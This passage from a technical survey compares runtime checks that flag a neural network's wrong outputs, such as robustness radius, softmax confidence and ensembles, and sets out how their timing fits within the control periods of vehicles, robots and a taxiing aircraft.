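The hypothesis holds for this network. The zeros are uncertain, because finding none in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent, or about 300 false alarms in the first row. Even so, the radius seems to do better than the on-off activation patterns described earlier, which caught 44 of 119 errors on a similar network but raised 157 false alarms.

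The gap was smaller on harder images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.7 percent accuracy, the average radius was 0.0017 for correct outputs and 0.0009 for wrong ones.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also found that misclassified images lie closer to the decision boundary. It suggests this is because training moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them, so images that are still wrong at the end tend to be near it. If this is the main cause, a robustness check should work best on errors that resemble the training images. The overturned truck may be far from the boundary, because no training step moved the boundary towards it.

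### Radius compared with softmax confidence

A designer also needs to know whether the radius catches errors that softmax confidence, which is almost free, would miss. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, compared the two as ways of detecting errors. They estimate the radius instead of proving it. Their fastest method picks one direction in which confidence in the predicted class falls quickly, and measures how fast the scores of the rival classes catch up along it. For each rival,

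estimated radius = (score of the predicted class − score of the rival) / (rate at which this gap closes),

and the smallest of these values is the estimate for the input. Suppose two inputs have a margin of 2, but the gap closes at a rate of 500 per unit of distance for one and 5,000 for the other. With two classes, softmax gives both the same confidence, whereas the estimated radii are 0.004 and 0.0004. The boundary may be closer in a direction the method did not try, so the estimate is not a certificate.

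The table shows results for a slower version, which searches along the chosen direction for the point where the label changes. Each pair of rows uses the same network. The last column gives the false alarms among correct outputs at the threshold that catches 95 percent of errors.

| Data set and accuracy | Score | AUROC | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 97.6% | Softmax confidence | 0.94 | 34% |
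| CIFAR-10, 97.6% | Estimated radius | 0.96 | 14% |
| ImageNet, 77.3% | Softmax confidence | 0.87 | 47% |
| ImageNet, 77.3% | Estimated radius | 0.85 | 53% |

The radius was better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet. The size of its advantage on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because the 34 percent is an average over three runs that differed widely. On ImageNet, catching nearly all errors with either score means rejecting about half of the correct outputs.

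A radius threshold that works for an ordinary network may not work once the network has been trained to be robust. Yan and Weng measured the median estimated radius of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, before and after adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images as training examples. The median rose from 0.0009 to 0.0033 for correct outputs and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for wrong ones. A check that required a radius of 0.0004 would therefore reject most of the ordinary network's errors but pass most of the robust network's. The AUROC hardly changed (0.829 before and 0.825 after), so a higher threshold could separate correct outputs from wrong ones about as well as before. On a different network, trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.95.

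A designer who wants to prove that an output is robust to sensor noise sets ε from the size of the noise, but the ε that best separates right from wrong outputs depends on the network and may be much larger or smaller.

Evidence also suggests that radius and confidence measure different things. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found very little correlation between certified radius and softmax score in the smoothed ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. The radius also depends only on the nearest point of the decision boundary. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) points out that two inputs equally far from the boundary can differ in how often real disturbances change their labels. Random disturbances will cross the boundary much more often when it curves around the input than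 when only a single point of it is that close.

### Comparisons across kinds of check

Researchers have usually tested each kind of check against others of the same kind. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare the different kinds on one task, detecting a classifier's errors. It covers six image data sets, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The test images include ordinary and corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and objects from new classes.

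Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the table gives this area as errors per 1,000 passed outputs, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Highest class score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
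| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 added | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers added | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Softmax confidence did best in the first three rows. The distance score did better when the new images came from CIFAR-10, but it missed more than twice as many errors as softmax on unfamiliar varieties of known classes. Across the whole benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat softmax confidence over a realistic range of errors, although some did better on new classes.

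The softmax baselines in that conclusion are the ordinary score and its average over 50 forward passes with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout often helped the smaller convolutional networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for instance, it lowered the measure from 93.0 to 81.4. But on unfamiliar tissue images it raised the measure for the transformer from 62.5 to 304, so a team can't assume that the extra passes will help.

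Softmax confidence also suffers from rounding. When one class score is far above the rest, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so all such outputs tie. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, or dividing the scores by a temperature first, easily fixes this. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. Some reported advantages over softmax may come from this rounding.

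Yan and Weng's 2025 figures mostly agree with the benchmark. They tested three published alternatives to softmax: ODIN, DOCTOR and RelU. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, ODIN and DOCTOR had the same AUROC as softmax, 0.864, and RelU had 0.801. On two CIFAR-10 networks, ODIN was slightly better than softmax and the other two were worse. The results for their own radius score differ from the benchmark's pattern on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The 2026 runway experiment by Dario and colleagues also supports the broader point that the best monitor depends on the source of the errors.

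An average over all thresholds can still mislead a designer who will use only one, so designers should compare checks at the pass rate they intend to run. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that if two risk–coverage curves cross, each check is better over part of the range. Suppose check A lets through fewer errors than check B when each passes half of all outputs, but more when each passes 95 percent. A vehicle that can stop only rarely should use B, even if A has the smaller area under its curve.

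### When better calibration hides errors

The earlier example of a perfectly calibrated network that catches no errors was artificial, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of the problem in real networks in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They trained networks with several methods known to improve calibration and measured how well the networks' confidence separated right from wrong outputs.

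Two of these methods are mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows their effect on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Its last column uses the same measure as the FD-Shifts table.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Errors per 1,000 passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1% | 0.908 | 9.9 |
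| Mixup | 3.0% | 0.869 | 15.1 |
| Focal loss | 1.6% | 0.907 | 10.7 |

Mixup improved calibration but made errors harder to detect. Focal loss improved calibration more and left error detection about the same. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a small probability, had the worst result, lowering the AUROC to 0.819 and raising the last measure to 24.5. Zhu and colleagues explain that label smoothing lowers the confidence of correct outputs, so their scores overlap more with those of the errors. Average confidence may then match accuracy better even though confidence has become worse at ranking correct outputs above errors.

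The damage varied. At one fixed threshold, mixup had a false positive rate of 41 percent, compared with 45 percent for ordinary training, which suggests that their curves cross. The differences between methods were smaller on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling made error detection slightly worse. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test images, which a real team can't do, the improvement was negligible.

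*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the finding to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, many of which also made errors harder to detect. A team that changes its training to improve calibration should therefore measure error detection again before keeping its old check.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by the wrong outputs it rejects rather than the unfamiliar inputs it recognises. Only some unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong outputs, and some familiar inputs do too.

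The runway detector, which errs on 20.2 percent of clean images and 29.3 percent of images in the heaviest fog, provides a rough example. If one image in ten is foggy and a monitor recognises fog perfectly, it rejects the 100 foggy images in every 1,000. About 29 of these are errors and 71 are false alarms. The monitor misses all of the roughly 182 errors on clear images, so it catches 14 percent of all errors, only a little more than the 10 percent that rejecting 100 images at random would catch.

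Detecting fog would be much more useful if the network nearly always failed in fog. Strong pixel noise caused errors on 81.6 percent of images, so a check that detected this noise perfectly would catch about 82 errors for every 100 images it rejected.

Guérin and colleagues confirmed in experiments on popular data sets that the monitor best at recognising unfamiliar inputs may not be the best at detecting errors. A high score on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for recognising unfamiliar inputs, shows that a method separates known classes from new ones. That matters if new objects are the main danger, but the score does not show how many errors on known classes the method would catch.

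Jaeger and colleagues make the related objection that it is a matter of opinion whether a slightly darker image counts as unfamiliar, whereas anyone with the right label can tell whether the output was wrong.

### What changes with an adversary

All of these error rates come from fixed sets of images. An attacker who knows how the check works can look for images that the network gets wrong but the check passes. Errors that are rare in ordinary operation may then become common, and the measured rates no longer apply.

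Liu and colleagues tested their radius check on images altered by several standard attacks. On the MNIST network, requiring a radius of at least 0.01 rejected at least 95 percent of the altered images from every attack. Most of these attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so the altered image lies just past the decision boundary and its radius is tiny. Images from attacks that made larger changes had larger radii. On the CIFAR-10 network, images from one such attack had the same average radius as correctly classified images, 0.0017, and the check could hardly separate the two groups.

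None of these attacks was designed to pass the check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check could aim for images with a large radius, though they expect such images to be hard to find on an accurate network. They also propose testing whether the radii of recent inputs follow a normal distribution. But on 9 of the 34 networks they trained, even the radii of correctly classified images did not follow one.

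*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten earlier detectors and concluded that altered images are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. The properties thought to distinguish these images were not inherent to them. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know which detector was in use.

A sound certificate holds no matter what the attacker knows, but only for changes of up to ε. The attacker can still make larger changes, exploit an image that the network already gets wrong, or make the check fail to force the system into its fallback.

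### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a detector is robust to changes of size ε, then a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 exists, although it may be extremely slow. Detecting an altered image is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

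Call a network and its check a robust detector for an original image if two conditions hold. The original image passes and gets the right label, and every image within ε of it either fails the check or gets the right label. The classifier then works as follows:

1. It receives an altered image, at most ε/2 from the original, which it does not know.
2. It searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that passes the check.
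3. It returns the label that the network gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image and passes the check. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and since that image passed the check, its label must be right. The classifier is slow because the ball contains far too many images to search, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

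The Lipschitz checks are fast. When run at radius ε/2, they also meet this definition for every original image that passes with the right label. The best CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table correctly classifies and certifies 81.7 percent of images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, so for those images it is a robust detector for changes of up to 72/255.

This gives a way to judge stronger claims. Suppose a developer reports a fast detector that works for 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images against every change of up to 72/255. The claim implies that a classifier, however slow, could label 95 percent of images correctly under every change of up to 36/255, far above the 81.7 percent proved for the certified network. Such a classifier may exist, but showing that it does would be a major result, and testing the detector only against a few known attacks does not show it.

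Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. This makes it more likely that the tests used attacks that were too weak, though it does not prove that the 12 claims were false.

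## Which checks fit within a control period

A controller with a fixed period must issue each command by a deadline, so it can only wait for checks that finish before then. Checks take anywhere from microseconds to minutes. Designers can still use a check that is too slow if they add hardware or accept delays or more false alarms.

### The time left for a check

The times for all the steps of one cycle have to satisfy

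sensing + network + check + control + actuation ≤ control period.

Suppose the period is 50 milliseconds, so the controller issues 20 commands a second. Sensing takes 10 milliseconds, the network takes 15, and control and actuation together take 5. That leaves 20 milliseconds for the check.

A confidence threshold, a Lipschitz margin and a rule about activations all fit easily, because they use numbers that the forward pass has already produced. One extra forward pass takes 15 milliseconds, so there is also time to run the network on a mirrored copy of the image and compare the two outputs. Interval bounds take too long, at about two passes or 30 milliseconds, as do four extra ensemble members (60 milliseconds) and randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies (1.5 seconds). These times assume that the passes run one after another on the same processor.

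The length of the control period alone is a poor guide to how much time a check can have. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun et al., 2026) lists the timing of several neural controllers at DIII-D, an experimental fusion facility. One has a 50 ms cycle with only 0.8 ms for its network, while another has a 20 ms cycle with 15 ms for its network. A third, which predicts sudden bursts at the edge of the plasma, has a 2 ms cycle with 0.2 ms for its network. A check would have to share with the network whatever time the other stages leave.

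Very small networks may run faster on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card, because sending work to the card and collecting the result takes a fixed time. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a network with 3,000 parameters responded within 0.0036 milliseconds in 99 percent of cycles on one processor core, compared with 0.028 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. A learned check on activations can be about this small, but if the main network runs on the card, the system first has to copy the activations to the processor.

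### The checks side by side

The table lists the main checks described so far. The fourth column applies to the example above, where there are 20 milliseconds to spare and each forward pass takes 15 milliseconds.

| Check | Extra forward passes | Extra memory | Fits in 20 ms | Time depends on the input | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence threshold | 0 | almost none | yes | no | nothing about this input; an error rate on average |
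| Conformal set with one label | 0 | almost none | yes | no | nothing about this input; the sets contain the right label at a chosen rate, averaged over all inputs |
| Lipschitz margin | 0 | almost none | yes | no | the same label throughout the ball |
| Activation patterns, boxes or rules | 0 | up to a few MB | yes | hardly | the activations match recorded ones, or no error rule applies |
| Nearest stored activations | 0, plus a search | about 100 MB | probably | no | the activations are close to recorded ones |
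| Last-layer Laplace | 0 | about 1 MB per class | yes | no | nothing proven; the estimated variance is low |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 per altered copy | working memory | one copy only | no | the output is stable under the changes tried |
| Interval bounds | 2 | working memory | no | no | the same label throughout the ball |
| Linear relaxation | a few to thousands | working memory, often large | no | somewhat | the same label throughout the ball |
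| Deep ensemble | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 more networks | no | no | the networks agree |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 to 50 | working memory | no | no | the variants agree |
| Randomized smoothing | 21 to 100,000 | working memory | no | only if it stops early | the same majority label throughout the ball, with high probability |
| Exact solver | no fixed number | grows during the search | no | enormously | the same label throughout the ball |

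The Lipschitz margin is the only check that fits within a control period and proves something about the current input, but it requires a network trained for it. A team that has to use an existing network can use only the other checks that fit, whose value depends on measured error rates.

### Why the worst case decides

A deadline is the time by which a result has to be ready. The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. A check is certain to meet its deadline only if this bound is within the deadline, and a short median time doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a check has a deadline of 20 milliseconds and a median time of 5, but takes more than 20 on one input in a thousand. At 20 commands a second, the controller runs 72,000 cycles an hour, so the check misses about 72 deadlines an hour.

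An exact solver's running time varies mostly with the input. A forward pass does nearly the same arithmetic every time, but its running time also varies, especially on a graphics card. A program on the CPU usually has to detect each new image, send the work to the card and wait for the result. The operating system can delay that program at any of these steps, and the card's driver does not guarantee how long its own steps take.

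Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, which makes the cards, measured the effect in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*. They ran five image classifiers 50,000 times each while other programs made heavy use of the disk and memory, and they reserved a processor core for the program that controlled the card. One classifier, EfficientNet-B0, had a median response time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its jitter (the longest response time minus the shortest) was 98 milliseconds. Its slowest run would have used up nearly two periods in the example.

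When Sinha and colleagues let the card run the loop by itself, the jitter fell to less than 0.1 milliseconds for all five networks. In a system that shows camera images on a screen, the same change cut the longest delay from camera to screen from 18.8 to 13.4 milliseconds. The average delay fell less, from 16.2 to 12.8 milliseconds.

Even so, the longest time measured in a test is not an upper bound. If 50,000 cycles pass without a missed deadline, the true miss rate could still be about 6 in 100,000 (at 95 percent confidence, if misses are independent), or four an hour in the example. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches and other features of modern processors give execution times a long tail. This makes a close upper bound hard to find, and a safe one is usually far above the times that occur in practice.

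Operating system settings can matter more than the network. Chen and colleagues ran a network once every millisecond on a processor core shared with four other busy programs. Although the network normally takes about 0.3 milliseconds, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Each late run delayed the next, and the median response time rose to 5.3 seconds. When they gave the network real-time priority, which lets it run ahead of the other programs, it missed none.

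Priority did not prevent missed deadlines when several networks shared a graphics card. A group of small networks met all their deadlines until Chen and colleagues added two large ones. The small networks, which ran every millisecond, then missed 8.8 percent of their deadlines because they had to wait whenever the card was running a large network. Merging the networks that ran at the same rate into a single program removed the misses, but each small network then took up to 0.82 milliseconds to respond, compared with 0.22 for the slowest one running alone. A slow check that shares a card with the perception network could delay it in the same way, so a team has to time the two together.

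### What a late command does

Delay makes a controller correct an error that has since changed. Suppose a vehicle has been 1 metre from the centre line for some time when its controller starts, and each command moves it back by 80 percent of the measured offset. The table shows the vehicle's offset in metres when the controller uses the current measurement and when it uses a measurement from one or two periods earlier.

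| Age of the measurement | After 1 period | 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods | 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One period | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.33 |
| Two periods | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | −1.08 |

With a delay of one period, the vehicle swings from side to side before it settles, and with a delay of two periods the swings grow without limit. A gentler controller that corrects 50 percent of the offset would still settle with a delay of two periods, but it would respond more slowly. So a check that adds delay may force the designer to accept weaker control even if it never rejects anything.

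Some systems always apply a command at the start of the next period, however early the computation finishes. Xu and colleagues describe this design, in which the delay is always one period, so the designer can allow for it in advance. In such a system, a check that fits in the time left in the period adds no delay. If the system instead applies each command as soon as it is ready, a 20-millisecond check delays every command by 20 milliseconds.

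Occasional missed deadlines are harder to analyse, because the delay changes from one cycle to the next. The system needs a rule for whether to cancel a late computation or let it finish in place of the next one. It also needs a command to use in the meantime, usually the previous command or zero. Xu and colleagues calculate how far each combination of rule and command can make a system deviate from the path it would follow with no missed deadlines.

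One of their examples is a model racing car whose controller runs every 20 milliseconds. They set a safety limit of 0.01 on the deviation in sideways position and heading. The system cancels late computations and sends a command of zero instead. If it never misses two deadlines in a row, the deviation is at most 0.0070. If it can miss two in a row, the upper bound rises to 0.0169, which is over the limit. The actual deviation may be smaller than this bound, so the car is not necessarily unsafe. The control loop is stable in both cases (the car eventually returns to its path), so a stability test alone would not distinguish them.

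In four simulated systems, repeating the previous command usually led to less deviation than sending zero. Letting a late computation finish and skipping the next one was never the best choice.

An output that fails a check leaves the controller without a new estimate for that cycle, just as a late output does. If the car can tolerate one such cycle but not two in a row, it can tolerate a single failed check, but not two consecutive failures or a failed check followed by a missed deadline.

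### A late verdict from a second processor

A second processor can run the check while the first one sends the command. In the example, the image is ready after 10 milliseconds and the command goes out after 30. If the second processor starts the four extra ensemble members at 10 milliseconds, it finishes at 70. By then the command has been in effect for 40 milliseconds, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second has moved 0.4 metres on an unchecked output.

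The second processor also can't check every frame, because each check takes 60 milliseconds and a new image arrives every 50. Checking every frame requires two extra processors that alternate. Smoothing with 100 copies in sequence would require 30 extra processors, and each verdict would come 1.5 seconds after the image, when the car has moved 15 metres.

Running several copies of a program on one small computer similarly delays each result. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a drone that estimates its position from camera images with a network on a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded board. One run takes 0.18 seconds, or 0.21 when the flight controller shares the board. Running several copies with staggered starts gives more estimates per second, but the copies compete for the same hardware, so each estimate is based on an older image,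 on average, by the time it arrives.

A check that finishes late is useful only if the system can still recover. A check can allow for the delay by covering the near future as well as the present.

### Checking a certificate a few seconds ahead

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work out how far ahead such a check has to look. They check a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state of a system and is negative in every unsafe state. A system that starts in a state where the number is zero or higher stays safe if the controller never moves it from such a state to one where the number is negative. Developers can train a small neural network to be a barrier function, but training does not ensure that this condition holds everywhere. An exact proof took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds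 for one with four such layers. The proof for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours.

Their monitor avoids most of this work by examining only the states that the system could soon reach:

1. It uses the limits on the controller's commands to compute a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time, called the lookahead.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the check passes.
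3. Otherwise, it looks for a place between the current state and the unsafe one where the barrier function is zero. The function is a ReLU network, so it is linear within each of many small pieces of the state space.
4. It checks the barrier condition on each piece along this boundary that the system could reach, which takes a set of linear inequalities per piece. If the condition fails anywhere, the monitor triggers a fallback.

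If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds (here ε is a time, not the radius of a ball) and the fallback needs h seconds to work, the lookahead has to be 2ε + h seconds. The check can take up to ε seconds, and its verdict must then hold for another ε seconds until the next one arrives. The remaining h seconds give the fallback time to work if the next verdict is a failure. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a vehicle that needs 2 seconds to stop, the lookahead is 2.2 seconds.

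The proof requires every check to finish within one observation period. For slower checks, Henzinger and colleagues suggest starting each one on a new processor thread and allowing for the extra time. If every check took 0.35 seconds, for example, the monitor would need four threads and a lookahead of 0.35 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.45 seconds.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a control period of 100 milliseconds. On the smallest network, the check took an average of 2.5 milliseconds with a lookahead of 4 seconds and 4.1 milliseconds with a lookahead of 20 seconds. The highest average in the main results was 10.4 milliseconds, for a 16-layer network with a lookahead of 16 seconds, in runs where the monitor found a violation. In the other runs with the same network and lookahead, the average was 4.1 milliseconds.

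These averages are well under 100 milliseconds, but the proof depends on the worst case, which the paper does not report. The paper warns that the check may slow down near the boundary, where there can be many pieces to examine. A shorter lookahead saves time but finds fewer violations. On the 16-layer network, which the exact proof had shown to be invalid, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds and in 181 with 20 seconds.

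*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes a related method that ran on ARM processors and AVR microcontrollers, which are far less powerful than a vehicle's main computer. The method is for systems that let a complex, unproven controller act until a simple, proven one has to take over. During operation, the switching program computes which states the system could reach, so it can safely leave the complex controller in control for longer. For an inverted pendulum, the method could guarantee safety in a region more than twice as large as an earlier method could.

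Both methods are fast partly because they work with few numbers. The satellite's state is three coordinates and three velocities, whereas a small camera image has hundreds of thousands of values. Both also require the current state as input. If a network estimates that state from an image, an error in the estimate can invalidate the result, and the network itself still needs a check.

### Checking only some frames

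A system with only one processor can spread a slow check over several periods. In the example, each period has time for one extra forward pass, so interval bounds would take two periods, four extra ensemble members would take four, and 100 noisy copies would take 100 periods, or 5 seconds.

The frames in between go unchecked. With the ensemble, an error that affects a single frame has a one-in-four chance of falling on a checked frame. An error that persists will eventually reach a checked frame, but it may start just after a check has begun on a frame without the error. With 100 noisy copies, the system would then take 5 seconds to finish that check and another 5 to find the error.

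A certificate for one frame usually does not apply to the next, because it covers only images within ε of the checked one. When the camera moves, most pixels change by much more than ε.

A check that runs rarely may also take longer each time, because processors slow down when mostly idle. In tests by Chen and colleagues on the same core, one network took 0.09 milliseconds when it ran 1,000 times a second and 0.23 milliseconds when it ran 400 times a second. Developers therefore have to time a check at the rate it will run.

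### Stopping at a time limit

A time limit caps how long any check can run. If a check has not finished by then, the system must treat it as a failure rather than a pass to preserve the guarantee. A sound check then remains sound, because it still passes only inputs that it has proved robust.

Counting a timeout as a failed check causes more false alarms. An exact solver can produce very many of them, because it takes minutes or hours to verify some robust inputs. The result also depends on how busy the computer is, so the same image may pass during a test and fail in a vehicle whose processor has other work. Developers should measure the pass rate on the vehicle's own computer with all its other programs running.

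The time limit must also be enforceable. A graphics card may be unable to interrupt a computation once it starts, so the program has to divide the check into short pieces and read the clock between them. If the longest piece takes 3 milliseconds and the check is allowed 20, the program must not start a new piece after 17 milliseconds.

Some methods still give a useful result when they stop early. For example, the variant by Fromherz and colleagues keeps track of the radius it has proved so far.

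### A fast check that triggers a slow one

The system can also run a fast check on every frame and a slow one only when the fast one fails. As with the cascades described earlier, this lowers the average time but not the worst case. If the slow check has to finish in the same period, the designer must reserve time for it in every period.

One way around this is to treat the frame as a missed deadline. Suppose a confidence threshold rejects an output 25 milliseconds into the period. The controller repeats its previous command while a second processor runs the four extra ensemble members. Their outputs must be ready 5 milliseconds before the end of the next period, which leaves 70 milliseconds for a computation that takes 60. If they agree with the original output, the controller can use it, although the image is by then one period old.

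This works only while rejections are isolated. Even if rejections were independent, a threshold that rejects one frame in ten would reject two in a row about once in 100 frames, or every 5 seconds. In practice they cluster, because a vehicle that drives into fog or dusk sends the network many difficult images in a row. The second processor then falls behind, and the controller may go without a new estimate for longer than the analysis of missed deadlines allows.

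### Batching

Running several copies of an image together can take little longer than running one, as the timings for randomized smoothing showed. When a network processes a single input, the hardware often takes longer to fetch the weights from memory than to calculate with them, and weights fetched once can be used for the whole batch. In the example, where one image takes 15 milliseconds, comparing it with four altered copies would add only 3 milliseconds if the batch of five took 18.

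In *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models on two embedded boards for robots. The last part of such a model starts from random noise, so it can produce several candidate sequences of movements from the same image. This part could process about 6 candidates at once on a Jetson Orin and 10 on the newer Jetson Thor with little extra time.

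They use the batch for something close to a repeated-run check. For each candidate they also generate a second sequence from slightly altered noise, and measure how much each movement changes. The robot follows a sequence for longer if its movements are stable, and otherwise looks again sooner. Inference was 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as when the robot always followed a fixed number of movements, because it called the model less often. The robot also succeeded at more tasks. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that stable movements are more accurate. When they always chose the most stable candidate and followed it for 1.9 movements on average, its error against recorded movements was close to that of a single movement from an ordinary sequence. But unlike a pointwise check, the method never rejects all the candidates, because it always picks one.

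Batching saves much less time when calculation is already the bottleneck. *GDEV-AI* (2026) reports that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, took a median of 24.8 milliseconds to process one image on a recent server processor without a graphics card. A batch of eight, apparently with the same network, took 174 milliseconds, about seven times as long.

### Small boards and large robot policies

The 15 milliseconds in the example would be optimistic for many systems. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for small devices, took about 80 to 250 milliseconds on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano. On such a system, the network alone would overrun a 50-millisecond control period.

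Large robot policies often take longer than a control period too. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that each call takes 150 milliseconds for the policy π0.5 and 206 for SmolVLA, while a control step lasts 50. *FutureRTC* (2026) defines the inference delay as the number of control steps that pass during a call, which is three for π0.5.

A faster computer helps but may still leave little time for a check. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) cites 27.9 milliseconds for the policy GR00T N1.7 on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and notes that this is not a worst-case bound. *FASTER* (2026) uses 30 commands a second as an example control rate for a robot, which gives a period of about 33 milliseconds. If the policy ran in every period, sensing, checking and control would have to share the remaining 5 milliseconds or so.

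Each call to such a policy returns a sequence of movements, and the robot carries out several of them before the next call. While the policy computes, the robot can stand still or continue with the old sequence. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that standing still limits the control rate, and that simply switching to the new sequence when it arrives makes the robot jerk.

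Sequences give a check more time, but any time it takes before the robot can use the new movements adds to their delay. In *Same Path, Less Time*, one method of joining sequences smoothly makes each call to π0.5 take 1.79 times as long, which raises the inference delay from three steps to six. A check that added as much computation would have the same effect. Smoothing methods cannot fully make up for long delays, since *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) found that several of them performed much worse at high latency.

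Some designs divide the policy into a slow part and a fast part. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), one module interprets the scene and the instruction about three to five times a second, and another uses the latest interpretation to compute movements at every control step. A check on the interpretation could take up to 200 milliseconds on a separate processor without falling behind the first module, but the movements would depend on an unchecked interpretation until the check finished. A check on the movements has to finish within a single control step. A small detector that reads the policy's internal features, like the one by Gu and colleagues, could do that because it needs only about a million multiplications.

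## What the system does after a failed check

After a failed check, the system can take another picture, steer briefly on the last estimate that passed, slow down, stop, or hand control to a simpler program or a person. In their TaxiNet study, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate how much a check and one such response improve an aircraft's safety.

### The taxiing aircraft

The study uses two safety limits from Boeing for a plane that steers by TaxiNet's estimates of its position and heading. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, beyond which it leaves the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. These limits are much looser than good steering requires. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested an early version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator, where Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the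 centre line.

Images vary with light, weather and the state of the camera, which are very hard to model, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate. For example, of 1,972 images taken with the plane heading right, the network estimated "right" for 1,017, "straight" for 744 and "left" for 211. In the model, a plane heading right therefore gets a correct heading estimate with probability 0.516. Position works the same way, with five bands from far left to far right. The controller then chooses left, right or straight on, and the plane's position and heading each change by at most one step.

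In this model the next state depends only on the current state and chance, so a program can calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway within a given number of moves. Three wrong commands in a row are enough to take the plane off the taxiway. A plane that is straight on the centre line turns right when it should go straight, then twice goes straight when it should turn back. This sequence has a probability of 0.9 percent in the model.

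The check uses the activation rules described earlier, which pass 82.1 percent of images. A second confusion matrix, built only from the images that pass, describes the estimates that reach the controller. If an image fails, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts after ten failures in a row.

Păsăreanu and colleagues show the resulting probabilities in a chart. Working through their published model by hand for nine moves gives approximately these figures:

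| Outcome within nine moves | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 7% | 4% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 9% | 4% |
| Neither | 84% | 92% |

The check roughly halves the danger, but a plane that leaves the taxiway once in 25 short runs is still far from safe. The figures are rough, partly because the published position counts for images that pass don't add up exactly. The confusion matrices also come from a finite set of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for this with confidence intervals, but their tool could not calculate them beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours.

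### Where the improvement comes from

The heading counts show which errors the check removed. "Right" in the first column is a direction.

| True heading | Images | Correct without the check | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Correct among outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 774 of 2,287 | 723 | 72.7% |
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 2 of 91 | 108 | 95.5% |
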